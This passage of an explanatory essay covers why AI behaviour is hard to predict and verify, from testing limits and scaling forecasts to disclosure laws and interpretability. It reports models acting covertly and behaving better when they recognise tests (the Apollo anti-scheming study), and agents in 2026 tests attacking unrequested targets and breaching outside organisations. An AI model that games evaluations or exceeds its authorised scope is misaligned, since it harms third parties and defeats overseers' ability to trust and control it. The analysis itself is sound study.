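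Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft designers want the software that keeps an aircraft flying to fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the same reasoning as above, testers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, but testing would have to start over after any change to the software.

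Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Engineers can plot how quickly they are finding and fixing bugs and extrapolate the curve, but nobody can check the extrapolation at the very low failure rates that matter. They can also have several teams write the same program separately and take the majority output. The calculated failure rate is then very low if the versions fail independently. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and confirming independence to the required precision would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for either single-version or multi-version software.

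Few people need a chatbot to be as reliable as flight software, but popular models get so much use that even rare failures add up. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, 1,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce it about 1,000 times a day.

Attackers can make a model fail more often than tests predict, because the prediction assumes that real inputs arrive at random, like the test inputs. Someone who wants a model to misbehave will search for the one prompt in a million that works, then use it every time and post it online. The failure rate for that user is close to 100 per cent, even if the developer measured a very low average.

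### When the test differs from the use

A failure rate measured in tests holds only under similar conditions. Engineers can often list the conditions in which ordinary software will be used and test each one, but they can hardly do this for a general-purpose program because, as MIRI warned, people keep using it in new settings.

A trained model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that older software rarely posed. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They studied covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against such actions, then tested them in a wide range of situations unlike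 those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Some of this improvement probably came from the models recognising tests, though the researchers could not say exactly how much. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not.

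An invented example shows how far this could distort a safety figure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the cases it classes as tests and 2 per cent of the cases it classes as ordinary use. It correctly classes 90 per cent of real tests, but also classes 10 per cent of ordinary uses as tests. The developer will measure a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, while users experience a rate of about 1.8 per cent, six times as high. Running more tests would make the developer's estimate more precise but no closer to the rate users experience.

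Developers can make tests more realistic, or sample from real use after release. Both help, although sampling finds failures only after they have happened to somebody. The experiment was also encouraging in two ways. Its situations were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, and the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the models' reasoning. Noticing it this way depends on the written reasoning continuing to reflect what drives the model, and whether it will is unsettled.

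### Average performance and particular abilities

Some properties of trained models are easy to predict. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, averaged over a large sample. As developers increase the computation C used in training, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = a/C^b + c, where a, b and c are numbers that they estimate from small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before its training was complete, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

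It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But other abilities didn't follow the trend. On a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, models below a certain size scored close to zero on arithmetic, while larger ones began to get sums right. This looked alarming for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

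Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a task requires ten correct symbols in a row and gives no credit for nine. A model that gets each symbol right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 per cent accuracy per symbol it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92 per cent of the reported cases on a large collection of tasks.

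Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have been right about where the jumps came from, but their result offers limited reassurance about prediction because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. For example, a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Forecasters can in principle track the accuracy of each symbol and work out when whole answers will become reliable, but they must know in advance which ability to track and how many steps it needs.

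An AI agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, if it cannot recover from mistakes. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about 90 per cent of such tasks. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore turn an agent that mostly fails at long tasks into one that mostly succeeds.

Forecasts made in 2025 have a mixed record, and the more accurate ones were about broad averages. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, it estimated recent growth at about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the best model thirteen months later would have scored about 166, close to GPT-6 Astra's actual score of 167.

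Forecasts of how long a task AI agents could complete did worse. The research group METR measures this by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it reported that this figure had been doubling about every seven months. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was one hour, so the trend pointed to a little over three hours a year later. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. A forecaster who noticed the trend speeding up and assumed a doubling every four months would have come reasonably close, at eight hours, but most people expected less. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

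These are all forecasts of what models will be *able* to do. No similar curve has a record of predicting how often a model will do something its developer did not want. The smooth trends are useful mainly for planning. For example, a developer that expects agents to manage a full day's work by next year can decide now what access they should have.

### Evidence on control from 2026

Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which nobody can. He listed possible causes, including malfunctions, security breaches, flawed programming and the speed of computers compared with people. He also thought it would be hard to regain control of a system designed to learn and adapt.

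In 2026, testers saw models exceed their limits in simulation, and a developer reported similar behaviour outside simulation. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

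The simulation hurt no one, and because the filters were off, 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this. The comparison between the models is more informative. The new model overstepped its limits more than four times as often as the old one, so anyone who had expected similar rates would have been wrong. OpenAI did expect Astra to be dangerous in capable hands and had classed it at the highest level of its scale for cyber risk. But forecasting that a model can attack computers does not predict whether it will attack the wrong ones without being asked.

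Anthropic's case involved real victims. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the company's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally) had broken into three outside organisations during tests going back to April. Code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration of the tests, so it had evidently expected the tests to stay within bounds. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

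These counts do not give a failure rate, because they do not include the tests that ended normally. The Anthropic incidents matter for step 2 because a developer with strong reasons to be careful, and close knowledge of its own models, wrongly believed that it had contained them. The incidents could also be read as human error, since the company was testing models' ability to hack, presumably expected hacking, and people had set up the tests wrongly. But people always set up the controls, and a control that works only when nobody makes a mistake is not very reliable.

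In Scherer's terms, this was a loss of local control and not of general control. Anthropic could still stop its models, and in August it said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. The tests could not establish that the model was safe, but they found a serious fault before release, and the company could still keep the model off the market.

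### The chess engine

Critics of step 2 often point out that people can predict what a program will achieve without predicting what it will do. Yampolskiy makes the same observation about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose developers could not foresee its moves but knew that it would try to win. Similarly, if a hospital knows that a scheduling program will produce a good timetable, it does not need to know how the program will do so.

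Not every surprise is a danger, and surprises are often the point of using AI. Scherer described C-Path, a program that learned to judge breast cancers from images of tissue. Pathologists expected the tissue around a tumour to be of some use, but in C-Path's analysis it predicted the outcome better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Because developers have a commercial reason to want such results, Scherer thought that they intend unforeseen behaviour in general, even if they do not intend any particular instance of it.

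But chess is a special case, since the program can only move pieces on a board. Surprising results from C-Path were also safe, since it only produced an assessment for doctors to consider. An agent with a bank account or a network connection can reach its goal in many ways, some of which damage things its instructions don't cover. Knowing that such an agent will probably succeed is not very reassuring, and may even be a reason for concern, because a capable agent is more likely to carry out a harmful plan that a weaker one would have abandoned.

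Developers also have less reason to be confident about a trained model's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down what counted as a win, whereas a language model's developers reward behaviour that looks right during training and hope the model has learned what they meant. The Apollo experiment was designed partly to measure the difference between what developers meant and what the model learned.

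An AI could be less capable than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Yampolskiy quotes this argument from Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety.

### People and markets

The earlier comparison with surgeons also applies to the theorems. As CSER notes, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Markets are a closer comparison, because they move fast and no one understands them fully. Regulators cannot predict tomorrow's share prices, but exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too far.

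This control needs no forecast, but it works only because every order passes through the exchange and a falling price is easy to measure. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control if it knows what to watch for. An open-weight model has no single point that all its uses pass through, and nobody has found a measure of an agent's misconduct as simple as a fall in prices.

The ways we govern people also rely on conditions that do not easily carry over to AI programs. Most people fear punishment, and they usually act slowly enough for someone to intervene. Their mistakes are also fairly independent, whereas every copy of a program has the same faults. An operator can reduce the risk of shared faults by using different models to check one another, but as Butler and Finelli pointed out, the operator cannot assume that the models will fail on different cases.

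### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept much of the evidence on unpredictability but deny that it calls for anything extraordinary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting firms to adopt them. The later stages are slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators already pay attention, so people have time to discover what goes wrong.

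Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A model that writes a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and why. They would therefore put the defences outside the model. Engineers already know how to limit a program's permissions, monitor it, require human approval for serious actions and shut it down when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

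Everyday experience supports their view. Even Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and that people use their phones without disaster. The 2026 breaches can also be read as supporting it. Computer security has long dealt with misconfigured tests by improving isolation, and Anthropic was able to stop the tests and fix them.

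Anthropic's models reached outside organisations during testing, before any customer had decided whether to adopt them for that kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to expose faults before much depends on the programs, but hospitals and banks that delay adoption are still exposed to agents that others are testing. Competition may also push firms to grant agents wide permissions sooner than they otherwise would, because an agent that must ask before every action saves little labour.

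Whoever sets the permissions still has to predict, to some extent, what the agent could do with them. This is manageable for the twelve-person firm's invoice agent, which could have a daily spending limit and a fixed list of suppliers. It is harder for an agent that writes and runs its own software, because a permission that looks harmless may combine with others in ways the operator did not consider.

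Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most uses of AI, where people can limit the program's powers and undo its mistakes. In those uses step 2 is false, or at least does not matter much, because ordinary controls are good enough. The case for step 2 is much stronger for capable agents with broad access, and for models that anyone can copy and alter. Over the next few years, who is right will depend largely on how many firms give their agents broad access, and whether they do so before learning how those agents fail.

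## What does disclosure reveal about an AI program?

Disclosure lets outsiders learn how a developer built and tested a program, and what has gone wrong with it. It reveals much less about what the program will do next, since the developer usually does not know that either. How much outsiders learn depends on which facts the developer discloses and to whom.

### What a developer can hand over

To be open about a chatbot, a company could release any of the items below. The instructions are the standing text that the company puts before every user's message. Users normally cannot see this text.

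| Item | What it lets someone check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Hand-written rules and limits; how the developer trained the model | What the model learned; whether this is the code in use |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input they try | How it responds to everything else |
| Training data | Whether it includes private or pirated material, or the questions later used as tests | What the model took from it |
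| Instructions | Whether the owner told the program to favour its own products, say | Whether the program obeys |
| Test results | How often the program failed in those tests | How often it will fail in use; which tests the developer left out |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

Publication reaches the most readers, but they include competitors and criminals. A regulator can keep secrets and compare companies' filings. An auditor may spend weeks with material that the company would never publish, though the public then has to trust the auditor's verdict. The choice of recipient matters most for a model's weights. They are the most useful item for studying its behaviour and the riskiest to publish, because anyone who has them can run the model as often as they like.

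For a trained model, source code helps more with control than with prediction. Suppose a client of the twelve-person firm reads the code of its invoice agent. If the code contains a fixed list of suppliers and blocks payments to anyone else, the client can find and check those lines. But the client can't tell from the code whether the agent would spot a forged invoice from a supplier on the list, because that depends on the model's weights.

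### Hibbard's case for publishing nearly everything

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has argued for AI transparency since 2008. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), he proposed that any AI system that communicates with the public over the internet should lose its internet access unless its owners publish its source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions they give it.

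Hibbard worried more about power than about accidents. Much of the most advanced AI research took place at companies that sell advertising, and he expected their systems to become brilliant at persuading people, both individually and through peer pressure, which could let a small group control everyone else. He did not think confidential audits would help, because the public would have to trust another small group, and industries have often captured their regulators. He argued that democracies could enforce disclosure by blocking systems whose operators keep secrets, just as China already blocks online services whose content it dislikes.

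Hibbard's proposal suits the danger he had in mind. If a company tells its chatbot to steer users towards a product or a candidate, publishing the instructions would expose this. Disclosure would reveal much less about behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic did not intend its models to break into three outside organisations, so readers would have been unlikely to find any such plan in its design documents. Enforcement would also be harder than Hibbard suggests, since someone can run an open-weight model at home and post its output through an ordinary account.

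### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Computers count votes, approve loans, choose taxpayers for audit and grant visas, and people who lose out often demand to see the code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that this demand is misdirected because seeing the code is not enough, partly because even experts can't always work out what a complicated program will do. An outsider also can't tell whether the published code is the code the agency ran. Some decisions depend on more than the code. If a visa lottery uses random numbers, an official could rerun a perfectly fair program until a friend wins.

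An agency can prove particular facts about a program while keeping the program secret, so seeing the code is not necessary. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable. For example, if a tax agency published its rule for choosing audits, tax cheats could use the rule to avoid being audited.

Disclosing source code is not enough to show how a trained model will behave. Two chatbots can have identical source code and behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different data.

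### Committing to a rule and proving its use

Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency fix its rule in advance and then prove that it applied that rule to everybody. Their method uses two tools from cryptography. A commitment, like a sealed envelope, hides its contents and prevents the sender from changing them later. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. A simplified version for tax audits might go like this.

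1. The agency writes its rule P, which might be to audit anyone whose deductions exceed 40 per cent of income. It picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(P, r), where H is a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to P, and the agency can't feasibly find a different rule with the same fingerprint.
2. For each taxpayer, the agency publishes a fingerprint d = H(x, s) of the data x that it used, with a fresh random number s. It gives s to the taxpayer, who can check that the agency used her real figures.
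3. The agency applies the rule and tells her the result, y = P(x).
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a rule with fingerprint c and data with fingerprint d, and that this rule gives y on this data.
5. If she sues, a judge can order the agency to reveal P and r, in private if necessary. The judge's expert recomputes the fingerprint and sees whether P is the rule that the agency chose at the start.

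The agency would also have to commit to its source of random numbers before a lottery draw, ideally with input from someone outside the agency, so that an official could not keep redrawing until he got the result he wanted. In a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll stressed that the method works even if some or all of the policy stays secret, and that it supports oversight after the fact, which is how courts usually work.

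The proof in step 4 shows that the agency applied its rule consistently, but the rule may still be bad. To check the rule itself, somebody has to look at it, or the agency has to prove something further about it, for example that it ignores a taxpayer's religion.

In principle, a developer could do the same with a trained model, with the weights and arithmetic taking the place of P, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. A model that uses 40 billion weights at a time does roughly 80 billion operations for each fragment of text it writes, and the proof has to account for all of them. Proving that a developer trained the model as claimed is harder still. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one leading type of proof as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for machine-learning training, though researchers are combining techniques to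 reduce it.

Models also change, so the developer would need a new commitment after every update, and a program that learns while in use might need one every day. Even if the model never changed and the proof were easy to produce, a court would learn less from it than from a proof about the tax rule. When the tax agency discloses the rule it committed to, the judge can read a sentence about deductions and decide whether it is lawful. The model's developer would disclose billions of numbers, which the judge could use to confirm which model made the decision, but not what policy it followed.

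The method may still have a narrower use for trained models. An auditor could record the fingerprint of the version they tested, and the developer could later prove that customers are using that version rather than a cheaper or less safe one.

### California's "trust but verify" law

Legislators have mostly asked for documents about models rather than the models themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

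Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and may not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. If a large developer fails to publish or report, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group.

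The duty to report on internal use may prove the most valuable, because the best-known breaches of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. But the incident rule seems poorly suited to those breaches. The critical incidents that National Law Review lists are unauthorised access to weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside all four. OpenAI, which in 2024 opposed California's plans to regulate frontier models, evidently saw a gap too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company now wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security.

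SB 53's design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning. A state that regulates before it understands the risks may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits, people may get hurt. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

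Disclosure has so far relied more on trust than on verification. An analysis by the California State Assembly acknowledged that SB 53 set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore choose which tests to describe and how vaguely to describe them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments, and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

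Defenders of the law can reply that a published promise is easier to enforce than no promise, and that an employee who knows the promise is false now has legal protection for reporting it. A company with a thin framework may also be embarrassed when a rival publishes a more detailed one. These pressures are real, but they work best against lies, and a company that leaves out an unflattering test has not necessarily said anything false.

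The Carnegie report largely accepts the criticism, though it calls the law a critical first step. In the year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases, so some risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. But California still had to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. The report says the state also needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Its writers know the subject well, but some readers may think they are too close to it, since by publication one had moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that collects the incident reports.

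### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with the California and Illinois laws because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York gives developers less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours, and sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

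The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose different information to different groups. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request. They must tell businesses that build on the model enough to understand what it can and can't do, and they must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the European Commission. This arrangement suits technical details that few members of the public could use, but outsiders can't judge whether the Commission is reading the documents carefully.

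### What developers say about training data

California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, covers only training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), anyone who offers a generative AI system to the Californian public must post a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, regardless of company size. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

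The frontier laws don't cover the twelve-person firm, but AB 2013 may, because it counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a substantial modification. If the firm's agent counts as available to the public, the firm must describe the data used to train it. The firm could easily describe its own invoices, but it may know little about the 20 trillion fragments that someone else used to train the original model. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes that a court may still need to decide how the law applies to licensed or built-in systems from third parties.

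An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings will usually learn little from these summaries. Popular AI found that OpenAI's summary lists only broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data generated by a program). In its more specific template, the EU asks large developers to list the web domains from which they took the most material, up to the top 10 per cent.

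### How open companies are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their AI models. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. But the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some of the fall therefore comes from a harder test and different companies, and the averages alone don't show how much.

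The gap between companies in 2025 is better evidence, because they all faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. So a company can meet nearly all the indicators and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to corporate customers who ask for documentation, and it has fewer frontier secrets to protect. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, since the companies with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer. A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because a developer earns credit for publishing a test result even if the result is bad.

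### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's training data law. It said that facts about its training data were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that forcing it to publish these facts violates the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak. It also called the law too vague to follow.

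Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to PPC Land's account of his order, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not shown that its own datasets were unusual. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products, and governments may regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

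The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

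The result could affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. If the court agreed in broad terms, companies could use the ruling to challenge SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. California wants the most lenient test, which courts have applied to plainly factual disclosures. Even Bernal's intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue and delay new rules.

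The best reply to xAI's trade-secret objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted training data summaries under the law without apparent difficulty, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. But the summaries are harmless largely because they are so general, and one detailed enough to let outsiders check a model might well help a competitor.

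Outsiders have good reasons to want more detail about training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a court brief warning that undisclosed data can hide personal information and "benchmark contamination". Contamination means that the test questions were in the model's training data, so its score overstates its ability. Anyone who relies on test scores to predict a model's behaviour needs to know whether this happened, and can't find out from a statement that the data included "public material".

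One compromise is to give the details to a regulator and a summary to the public. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens the legal objection but may also defeat part of the purpose of disclosure. The compromise looks reasonable for detecting contamination, since a regulator could search the training data for the test questions without publishing either. It does not answer Hibbard, who would ask why anyone should trust the regulator.

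### Help for attackers and careless builders

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected on security grounds to the newly founded OpenAI's promise to share its research widely. He argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, publishing the method helps the least careful builders, because they can finish sooner by skipping the safety work. OpenAI's founders hoped that spreading AI among many people would stop any one of them from dominating. Alexander thought this might work if AI improved slowly, but not if one system could quickly get far ahead of the rest.

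Hibbard answers that criminals who want to reach the public over the internet would have to be transparent too, so the police could see what they were doing. This is the weakest part of his case, because criminals do not usually comply with registration rules, and someone who uses a published model to find flaws in a bank's software does not need to reach the public.

Alexander's objection is strong against publishing the weights and training methods of the most capable models, but much weaker against publishing safety frameworks, test results and most incident reports. A careless builder can learn from these what can go wrong without getting the means to cause it. An incident report may contain a working attack, but the custom in computer security is to tell the maker first and publish after the repair. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair the copies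 others have downloaded.

### More than anyone can read

Hibbard admits that his proposal would produce an enormous amount of material, but he argues that auditors would have to analyse it anyway and that the public would do so more thoroughly. However, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the web's traffic, remained in public source code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

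Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, thought that having more people read a learning program would not help, because no human can trace how it reaches its decisions. They imagined a bank that forbids its loan program to use race or any substitute for it, such as a postal code. Black applicants sue and show that the bank rejected them while lending to white applicants with the same or worse credit scores. An expert witness could not tell the court from reading the program whether a programmer had deliberately introduced the bias or the program had learned it from the data.

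One proposal is to have AI programs inspect other AI programs. These "AI Guardians" would include a monitor that keeps a self-driving car within the law and an interrogator that finds out whether a bank's program misused medical records. The idea is sensible for jobs with a clear standard, such as checking a car's speed. The interrogator's task is much harder because it would have to explain why another program acted as it did, and researchers in the field of interpretability are still working out how to do that. A court would also need grounds for trusting the interrogator's findings, and the interrogator may be just as hard to understand as the program it examines.

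The imaginary plaintiffs proved discrimination by comparing applications with decisions, without reading the program. A regulator with access to the model could go further by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a postal code. Establishing intent might not require reading the weights either. The court could read the bank's instructions to its programmers, the records of how they chose the training data, and their emails, and would probably learn more from these than from the weights.

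## Can researchers read what a trained model is doing?

Researchers can read parts of what a trained model is doing, which lets them explain some answers and find some hidden faults, but they cannot yet rule out dangerous tendencies. They have two kinds of evidence. One is the model's internal activity, which interpretability researchers try to translate into terms people understand. The other is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which is much easier to read but does not always give the real cause of the answer.

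### Why having the weights is not enough

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. In each layer, the weights determine how strongly thousands of units, called neurons, respond. Anyone with the weights can record every response exactly. If each neuron responded to only one concept, such as Texas or capital cities, researchers could label them all and use the labels to follow what the model was doing.

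A single neuron typically performs several unrelated functions, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probable reason is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. It represents Texas by the activity (1, 0), rabbits by (−0.5, 0.87) and tax by (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, and rabbits and tax each use both neurons. Someone who watched only the first neuron would learn very little, because it has the same value for rabbits and tax. A researcher can test for a concept by multiplying its pattern by the observed activity, number by number, and adding the results. When only Texas is present, the test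 for Texas gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. When rabbits and tax occur together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), and the tests for rabbits and tax each give only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well if few concepts are present at once.

### From features to an explanation

Researchers try to recover a model's concepts with a sparse dictionary, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of patterns called features. They can then trace how the features produce an answer.

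1. They record the model's activity h while it reads a very large amount of text.
2. They train the dictionary to approximate h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern and each f is its strength. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time.
3. They look at the passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".
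4. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens the others and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
5. They delete the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings.
6. They alter those features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

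Lindsey and colleagues used a variant that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in full. Their dictionary has 30 million features and is trained to reproduce what the neurons do, so it can replace them. Because the reproduction is imperfect, the graph includes error terms that make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

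One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps or memorised a link between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

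The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

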